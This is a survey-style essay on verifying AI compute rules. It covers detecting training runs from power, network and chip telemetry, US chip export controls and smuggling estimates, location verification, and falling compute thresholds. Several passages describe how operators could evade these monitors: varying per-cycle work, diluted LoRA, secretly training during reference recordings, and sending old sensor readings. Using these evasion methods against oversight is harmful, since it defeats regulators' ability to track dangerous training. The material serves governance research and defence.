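During training, thousands of chips compute and then exchange results roughly once a second, and the power use of the whole data centre rises and falls with this cycle. Chips answering users' questions have no such steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software designed to find the rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, using a meter that takes just two readings a second, the software detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that nobody was hiding, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases.

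The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding the training. The most effective was to vary the amount of work in each cycle widely, which hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the software still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs. In small-scale training experiments, a developer using this disguise needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to get an equally good model. So a cheap meter could make hiding expensive even when it fails to detect the training. These results depend on a simulated data centre, and the software would also flag other equipment with a similar rhythm.

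In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. They could tell training from everything else with 97 per cent accuracy. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the model's parameters, which doesn't happen when a model is only answering questions.

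The hardest disguise to detect, called diluted LoRA, mixed answering questions with brief updates to a small set of added parameters. The detector caught it 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model, until Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule specifically for detecting the update, which raised detection to at least 98 per cent. The four disguises they tested slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

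A regulator could read the chip's own sensors instead of using the probe. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari, reports 98 per cent accuracy with this method, but 43 per cent against the disguise that was hardest to detect. The worse problem is that the operator controls the software that reads the sensors, and could send the regulator old readings from permitted work.

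Most of these detectors learn from examples of training, so a disguise that nobody thought of may get past them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tested software that learned only what the declared work looked like on a particular chip and raised an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, typically within three seconds, and at least 99.9 per cent of the recordings that contained other disguised training.

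But the monitor is easy to sabotage. The inspector has to record the declared work first, and the operator can secretly train a model during the recording. In one test, after 90 seconds of training was mixed into 28 minutes of reference recordings, the monitor detected none of the training disguised in one particular way. It showed no sign of a fault and still recognised ordinary training when Kimpson tested it.

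The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At that rate, a data centre with 29,000 chips would produce about 79,000 false alarms a day. An inspector would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips raised alarms at the same time. That seems reasonable for large training runs, which use thousands of chips at once, but none of these studies tested it.

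### How much computing can power readings hide?

A compute threshold depends on the amount of computing, and power readings are much worse at measuring that than at recognising training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead.

The meter measures only total energy use. The operator can change the energy used per operation through the chip's settings, the number format and the values of the numbers it multiplies. Suppose an honest operator might use anywhere between 1 and 1.5 units of energy per operation on the declared work. A cheat who does that work at 1 unit per operation can use another half a unit per operation for hidden work. If hidden operations also use 1 unit each, the cheat can do one for every two declared operations and keep the total within the honest range.

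Researchers found that an operator using Nvidia A100 chips could hide operations equal to at least 41 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. Their worst-case estimate was 116 per cent, which can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden work can use a faster number format. If the inspector could also rerun the declared work and check the chip's settings, the amount that could be hidden fell to 5.9 per cent in the most favourable case.

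Over 100 days, 30,000 H100s have a theoretical capacity of about 2.6 × 10^26 operations. If the A100 results also held for H100s, a regulator relying on power readings alone could miss about 10^26 of these operations, enough to train a model at California's threshold. Even in the most favourable case, the regulator could miss 5.9 per cent of them, or about 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold.

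### Recording network traffic

An operator that trains a model in secret will usually want to get the model, or its answers, out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. For each piece of data that passes, the device would compute a hash, a short string that works like a fingerprint. Nobody can work out the data from the hash or, in practice, find other data with the same hash.

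The inspector keeps the hashes while the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data and show that it came from work the operator had declared. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one misreported record, however large the data centre is.

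The device would not stop anyone from training a secret model inside, and inspectors would have to make sure nobody had laid another cable. It is only a design so far, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting traffic instead of recording it. An operator could divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text answers but would be too slow for the data that chips exchange during a large training run. Inspectors would then only have to check the wiring. However, researchers keep finding ways to train models over slower connections, which weakens this approach.

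### Building the monitor into the chip

A chip that reported its own work reliably would be more informative than any outside sensor. An H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia built the counters to find faults, and an owner who controls the software can tamper with the results. The chip also has a security feature called confidential computing, which uses a secret key fixed in the chip at the factory to sign a statement about which code the chip is running. According to Ansari, the feature doesn't yet work for jobs spread over many chips, so it can't cover a frontier training run.

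Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop proper monitoring features, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If a company started now, that point would come between 2032 and 2034. The features could spread faster if the world's computing capacity keeps doubling every nine months, since today's chips would then make up only about 6 per cent of it in three years. But millions of today's chips would still exist, and 29,000 of them are enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

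Trust may be an even bigger obstacle than time. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody can inspect the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. China would have little reason to believe that a monitor designed by Nvidia did nothing besides monitoring, and the United States would have the same doubt about one from Huawei. Monitoring devices separate from the AI chips can use simpler, older chips that both sides can inspect or even manufacture together. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months of concentrated work to develop.

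### Recomputing parts of a training run

A developer might admit to a training run but lie about its size or data. To detect such lies, Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips regularly save a hash of the model's parameters while the developer keeps a full record of the run. An inspector would repeat the calculations for a few stretches of the record and compare the results with the hashes.

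Inspectors who know the exact starting state and the data can check a training run by repeating a few steps, which will match those of an honest run apart from tiny rounding differences. They can't check it by redoing the whole run from a different random starting point. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest runs of the same procedure that start from different random points end with different but equally valid parameters.

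This means checking takes little compute. If a developer trains a model as large as Llama 3.1 in a million steps and fakes 1 per cent of them, an inspector who repeats 300 random steps has a 95 per cent chance of finding a fake one. 200 H100s could repeat those steps in about two days. If the developer has faked only 100 steps, the chance falls to 3 per cent. Spot checks should therefore be good at catching large lies about the amount of compute, but bad at catching a small amount of forbidden data.

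Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a working system of this general kind, although their aim was to make AI research easier to trust. At every training step, the system adds a fingerprint of the model to a tamper-evident record, and it repeats randomly chosen steps. They tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters; Llama 3.1 is 200 times as large as the largest of these. For the largest model tested, training took up to 19 per cent longer and used up to 11 per cent more memory.

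These records cover only runs the developer has declared. To find the others, an inspector has to add up the computing time in the declared runs and compare the total with what the data centre's chips could have done. This again raises the problem of measuring how heavily the chips were used.

### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

The main objection to monitoring is that proving compliance can reveal sensitive information. To repeat a training step, an inspector needs the developer's code, data and parameters, which are some of the most valuable trade secrets in the world. Governments have more to lose, because an army that uses AI chips for planning or codebreaking won't want a rival to know what the chips are doing, or even where they are. Harack and colleagues call this the trade-off between transparency and security and consider it the central political problem for some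 agreements.

Under one proposal, the countries involved would build a neutral data centre together. The developer's data centre would send out only hashes. When an inspector asked to check something, the developer would send the actual data, encrypted, to the neutral site. A program there would confirm that the data matched the earlier hash, test whether the work followed the rules, and release only the verdict. Both sides would inspect the equipment and programs beforehand. The inspecting country could keep its tests secret so that the developer couldn't prepare for them.

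Cankaya and colleagues address a related fear, that the monitoring device is itself a spying tool. A passive splitter in the optical cable gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so the operator can confirm that the inspector receives only hashes.

This answers, at least in theory, the claim that a country must reveal its secrets to prove compliance. In practice, the neutral data centre would hold the secrets of several rival powers, making it perhaps the most attractive target for spies anywhere. It would also need fast AI chips, which nobody can fully inspect. Secure hardware has been broken before. Ansari lists attacks, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt, that broke the protected areas in Intel's processors. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order".

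The conflict is much milder when a government regulates its own companies. California could send inspectors into OpenAI's data centres under a duty of confidentiality, as governments do with banks and drug manufacturers. The company would still worry about leaks, and about inspectors who later take jobs with its rivals, but neither side would need a neutral data centre.

Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring could concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever runs it. They recommend limiting it to very large amounts of compute. If a monitoring system can switch chips off, they also want several parties to approve any enforcement action it takes.

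### How soon could governments rely on it?

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules on computation in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions: developers can split training between many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, better algorithms quickly reduce the compute needed for a given capability, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties have to cover that secret work too. A regulator's task is easier if some of these assumptions do not apply, as with a domestic rule that exempts the military. The researchers expected only limited verification of rules on AI in weapons, even after five years.

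Baker and colleagues, writing in the same month, divide the methods into six layers. Three are technical and use features built into chips, separate devices that tap the network, and separate devices that measure things like power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies. They argue that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance without the others. Two layers that each caught 70 per cent of violations would together catch 91 per cent, as long as the same method of evasion didn't defeat both. They expect that, for now, determined violators could get around the three technical layers.

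Scher and Thiergart largely agree, though they rely more on physical inspections while the technology matures. They say that the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research. They also doubted that power readings could identify training if a government was trying to hide it. The 2026 experiments are more encouraging, but Kimpson's corrupted recordings and the hidden-compute estimates suggest that this doubt was partly right.

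Seventeen months into the five years, researchers have tested power probes on single chips, simulated a data centre's electricity use and designed a network device. None of these tests took place in a working data centre or involved an opponent with a government's resources. At this pace, an agreement between the United States and China that relied on technical monitoring would not be ready by 2030.

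A government could start monitoring training runs above 10^26 FLOP on its own territory much sooner. The sites needed for such runs are hard to hide, many developers rent their chips from companies that keep detailed records, and hundreds of employees are likely to know about each run. The legislature would have to require reports and pay for inspectors. So far, neither the EU nor any American state makes compute providers report who is training on their chips.

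## How well have controls on AI chips been enforced?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. No other AI-related rule has been tested for so long in so many countries. American companies design most of the chips, a Taiwanese company makes them, and server builders and resellers in several other countries may handle them before they reach a data centre.

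The controls apply to people who sell, ship or resell chips, and they don't require developers to test, report or limit anything. Their purpose is to keep computing power from China, which never agreed to them. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so Chinese police have no reason to help. This makes the controls harder to enforce than a treaty China had signed, although enforcement is easier in another respect because chips are physical objects and very few companies make them. If the United States can't keep track of chips under these conditions, other rules that depend on knowing where chips are will be hard to enforce too.

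### Four years of changing rules

Earlier US restrictions covered chipmaking equipment and particular companies, such as Huawei. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, began requiring licences for all chips with certain characteristics. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) describes how BIS closed loopholes a year later. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by April 2025, when the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for that chip too. The department lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports.

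The most ambitious version of the controls, the AI Diffusion Rule, was never enforced. The Biden administration published it in its last week as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system with different tiers of countries, and would have controlled exports of the weights of some closed models. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally withdrew the rule.

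Meanwhile, the United States relaxed its controls on China. Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip there, according to a Reuters timeline in BNN Bloomberg's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang got entangled in a China chip and spy* (2026). A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review.

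Each shift also changed how much smugglers could earn. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China during the three months when the H20 was restricted.

### How many chips did smugglers bring into China?

The most detailed estimate of AI chips diverted to China is in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI compute in China and 3 per cent of the world's.

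Epoch AI estimated how many chips were smuggled into China by looking both at where they leave the legal supply chain and at where they reach Chinese buyers. For the first approach, it added up the cases of diversion (the illegal redirection of goods from the approved buyer to someone else) in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and scaled it up to account for undiscovered smuggling.

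The estimate depends most on its last step, the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had probably found about 25 per cent of the smuggling, but that the true share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. It based the 25 per cent partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the figure is an analogy rather than a measurement. The diversion side of the estimate gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. At a 25 per cent detection rate, this corresponds to roughly 132,000 that were detected and actually reached China. The table keeps the 132,000 fixed and changes only the detection rate. Its last column assumes that China obtained another 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories, as Epoch AI's figures imply.

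| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) | Share of China's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million | 52% |
| 25% | 530,000 | 31% |
| 50% | 260,000 | 18% |
| 80% | 170,000 | 12% |

Smuggling was either China's main source of AI compute or a fairly minor one, depending on the detection rate. If officials detected 25 per cent of the shipments, they would have stopped a smaller share, because when they catch a smuggler, they often find records of earlier deliveries that they can no longer intercept.

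For its resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold. Wall Street Journal reporters had counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and New York Times reporters had found nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock the chips. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers for that year, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. It allowed for much larger sellers during the H20 restriction, because the Financial Times had found one that sold almost $400 million worth of chips. It then added about a fifth for chips that buyers imported without a dealer. The median estimate was 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

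The two results overlap a good deal, which is somewhat reassuring, but they aren't fully independent. Five cases appear in both, and the Financial Times may have described some of the same servers that prosecutors later listed in an indictment.

Epoch AI also compared its results with two earlier estimates. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first, for 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the publication ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025. Figures below are in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

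| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's figures are higher mainly because it thinks smugglers moved newer and faster chips. The two-year totals are closer when measured in number of chips, at 378,000 and 466,000. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI based its resale model on CNAS's. All three estimates could contain the same error about how many chips a typical seller handles.

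### What prosecutors have proved

Two cases account for almost 90% of the compute on Epoch AI's list of diversions. In the larger one, prosecutors charged three men in March 2026 over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion of servers made by Supermicro, a Californian company. Prosecutors say the men sold the servers to a front company, which passed most of them on to China, and that dummy equipment fooled inspectors. Epoch AI noted that the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million of servers reaching China, all in April and May 2025.

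One of the three, a broker, pleaded guilty in October. Another has pleaded not guilty, and the third is a fugitive. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced that on 8 December prosecutors added a Chinese executive, who is believed to be in China, to the case. A court has therefore accepted the broker's guilt but has not confirmed the total of $2.5 billion. Supermicro is not a defendant and calls the alleged conduct a violation of its policies.

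The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore with data centres in Malaysia. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips, most of them newer than the H100, would equal about 111,000 H100s. But they may be in a warehouse or another country, and Epoch AI's estimate of how many went to China ranges from none to all of them.

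The December indictment goes further, describing Megaspeed as a company that "facilitates the diversion" of Nvidia technology, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), an Associated Press report. Megaspeed is not a defendant and has said that its business is lawful. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. The new charges also connect the two largest cases, which Epoch AI had counted separately, so its total may include some chips twice. However, Epoch AI understood that Megaspeed's suppliers were Nvidia and a server company other than Supermicro.

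The cases prosecutors have proved are much smaller. One on Epoch AI's list, which rests on a plea deal, involves 1,776 H100s. Prosecutors may prove more cases. In October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles who is accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026).

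### A small agency and a profitable trade

BIS looks for diversion using trade and licence records, intelligence reports, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to buyers abroad. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that these methods do find smugglers but that the system is struggling. American officials have difficulty intercepting chips that are both made and sold in Asia, and each resale is another opportunity to divert them. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first export.

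Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* blames the agency's "extremely constrained resources" and calls a crackdown almost impossible. The indictments show that this is too strong, but cases do move slowly. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and prosecutors first set out their accusations in an indictment in December 2026. By then, any chips that reached China could have been used to train models for well over a year.

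The agency's independence is also in question. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarizes a New York Times report, based on unnamed officials, that Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from the Commerce under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler. The Justice Department later took over the case. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". If the report is accurate, it suggests that an inspector's willingness to pursue a violator depends on superiors who may have other priorities.

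Smugglers have a strong incentive because restricted servers can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. A smuggler who pays $100 and sells for $150 breaks even if officials seize a third of shipments. At a resale price of $200, officials would have to seize half. If most diversion goes undetected, they seize far less than this, and seizures alone won't deter smugglers.

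Prison might deter people from breaking the export rules, since Americans who do so wilfully face up to 20 years. This is a much more serious threat to an individual than California's $1 million fine is to a frontier developer, but it only works on people the United States can arrest, which excludes two of the four people charged in the Supermicro case.

### Renting chips instead of smuggling them

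Until November 2026, a simpler option for a Chinese company was to rent restricted chips in another country. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes these rented chips because using them was generally legal.

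The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes much of this gap. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

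"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

At the speed assumed earlier for training runs, 760 H100s would take about 38 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and more than a year to reach 10^25, the EU's upper threshold. The limit is low enough to affect far more than frontier training. Clusters of that size are also far too small for satellites to spot reliably, so officials will have to rely on sales and customer records.

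Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers", which share work and data over a network as one system. So an operator can't avoid the rule just by splitting a customer's work across connected buildings. A customer who rents smaller amounts from unconnected companies would be harder to catch, for the same reason that providers struggle to notice customers who split a training run.

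An exporter needs this licence only if it has "knowledge", at the time of the sale, that the chips will go to such a data centre. Under US export regulations, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. The rule also directs sellers to investigate who owns their customers. But a seller who investigates properly and is deceived by a convincing front company probably hasn't violated the rule.

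A data centre operator also needs a licence if it begins serving Chinese companies above the limit after the chips are sold, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one or "face future export restrictions". That threat could work well on a Malaysian operator with no staff or assets in the United States, because it will need new American chips every few years to stay competitive. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements open to challenge.

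The US government also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Sales to companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the seller reports them. The government has also threatened import restrictions and tighter controls on countries that tolerate evasion. China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures in response, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

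The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to enforce these controls, but it didn't write the rule on remote access. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen this happen before. BIS was already struggling to track hardware shipments, and it must now also find out who is using chips remotely through companies that may hide their owners.

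### Checking where a chip is

Location verification could make part of that work cheaper. The version that has attracted most interest relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip replies, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance to the chip ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2.

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply in 5 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the round trip is at most 1,500 kilometres and the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. It could be in Malaysia but not in China, because even the island of Hainan, in China's far south, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. The real distance is shorter than 750 kilometres, because signals move through optical fibre at about two thirds of the speed of light and rarely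 take a straight route. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, which is meant to stop another computer from answering for it.

Delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer. For this reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, describes the method as harder to fool than satellite positioning, though much less precise. Enforcing export controls only requires knowing which country a chip is in, but even that may be difficult to determine near a border.

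Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues compared five kinds of check: physical inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes signal timing. They asked whether each was accurate and secure, whether its results could be verified, and whether inspectors could repeat it. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

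The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions about costs and smuggling. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. This result is strong for a simulation, but it depends on the range of assumptions, and no government has run such a system on exported chips at scale. The researchers also said signal timing has serious limitations and recommended supplementing it with inspections.

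The two methods seem to complement each other well. A chip that doesn't reply may be broken, switched off or disconnected, so one missing reply doesn't prove a violation. But if 3,000 of a company's 10,000 chips stop replying, BIS knows where to send its few inspectors. This reduces the effort needed to find a violation, which, in the inspection game described earlier, reduces cheating more reliably than a higher penalty does.

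### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location verification. It came close to passing in December 2026. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On 8 December, negotiators included the act in the annual defence bill, alongside two other bills on exports of chips and chipmaking machines. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. On 9 December, the defence bill still had to clear the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport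 till Kina* (2026). It would also need the president's signature.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable. Signal timing is one of about four options, and periodic visits to the buyer are another. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that any one option would satisfy the bill and that "periodic" visits needn't be unannounced. This objection is reasonable because a smuggler with warning can prepare for a visit, especially after the alleged use of dummy servers in the Supermicro case. The Commerce Department could fix the problem by choosing a stricter option.

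The chip industry has the opposite objection. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, has since said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could of course do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says nothing was in writing and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account isn't neutral, but it fits CSET's findings. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also presents several methods as ready within about a year.

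Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* questions whether tracking can work at scale, and adds that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or training a model for a Chinese one. This is true, and it is why the United States needed a separate rule on remote access, but it isn't a good argument against finding chips that have left Singapore.

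CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the risk that foreign buyers will stop trusting American chips that report on their owners. It also asks whether technical controls can replace enforcement by institutions. They probably can't, because a list of missing chips is useful only if somebody investigates it, and technical controls don't make the chips already in China easier to recover.

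### Did the controls hold Chinese developers back?

A leak of 660,000 H100-equivalents amounts to about as much computing power as xAI had at the end of 2025, enough for more than 20 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP. The controls have not kept China from building advanced AI. Three Chinese developers have trained models above 10^25 FLOP, and Chinese open-weight models have stayed within months of the American frontier.

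The controls have still made computing power scarcer in China. Buyers there have paid up to double the normal price for smuggled servers and rented chips in Malaysia, which they would not do if they could easily get what they needed. Tang and Tran (2026) argue in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that H200 sales help Chinese companies offset a shortage of compute for training frontier models, which suggests that the restrictions had been hurting them. Epoch AI's central estimates are that China had 8 or 9 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 even with the smuggled chips, and would have had under 6 per cent without them.

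The controls account for only part of the gap. American companies have also spent far more on data centres, and China rejected H20s it could have bought legally, partly in favour of its own chips. Nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought in an open market.

How much smuggling is acceptable depends on the rule. The United States wants to stay ahead of China, and losing 3 per cent of the world's compute to smugglers is tolerable for that purpose. A worldwide ban on training above 10^25 FLOP would need much stricter enforcement, because a developer could break it by running 2,900 H100s for 100 days. That many chips is less than half a per cent of what smugglers have probably already brought into China.

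## Which AI development would compute monitoring miss?

A regulator that knew where every AI chip was could still miss a dangerous model trained on too few chips to attract attention. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes the fullest case that this will happen. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a limit on training compute works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and any model that can be trained below the limit is harmless. Barnett thinks most of the trends weakening these conditions are difficult or almost impossible to reverse.

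### More efficient algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less training compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, a developer can match a 10^26 FLOP model with only 10^24 FLOP after

ln 100 ÷ ln r years.

If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, it will fall by a factor of 100 in 4.2 years. A 100-day training run would then need about 290 H100s instead of 29,000, and satellites would probably not find a cluster that small.

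Threefold a year is near the low end of current estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers it from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets about 3.5 from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* is 10. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its estimate only on the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute. The results of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) come to about 2.2 a year for models of 10^23 FLOP, but they cover only changes to algorithms, not better training data.

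| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2-fold | 5.7 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold (1.9 to 37) | 3.6 years (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 2 years (1.2 to 6.6) |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 1.1 years |

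Published estimates range from 1.1 to 300, and Epoch AI warns that its best guess might change from one day to the next. A legislature that picks a threshold today therefore can't tell whether that threshold will last one year or six.

Some of this erosion has already happened. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, which puts it above the EU's upper threshold. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took about a fifth as much compute and is below the threshold. Yet it scores 20 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores, more than twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

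There is some evidence that small developers benefit less from better algorithms than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports one comparison in which switching from an older network design to a modern one cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If savings keep growing with scale, a developer limited to small runs misses much of the gain. But the largest experiments used only 10^18 FLOP, five orders of magnitude less than the models they are supposed to explain. Epoch AI also thinks better data accounts for a large part of the progress, and good data helps small runs too.

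If this trend continues, a fixed cap on training compute will stop working unless someone keeps lowering it. Barnett would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, and suggests interviewing researchers regularly, since few people can advance the frontier. Restricting research seems very hard to enforce, and would be harder still if AI did the research itself. Duties to report incidents or test models before release can still work if the law uses something other than training compute to decide who must comply.

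### Training spread over many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of training across several locations. In the first, large companies link their own data centres, which has already produced several frontier models. In the second, volunteers and small companies pool chips over the internet, with nobody in overall control.

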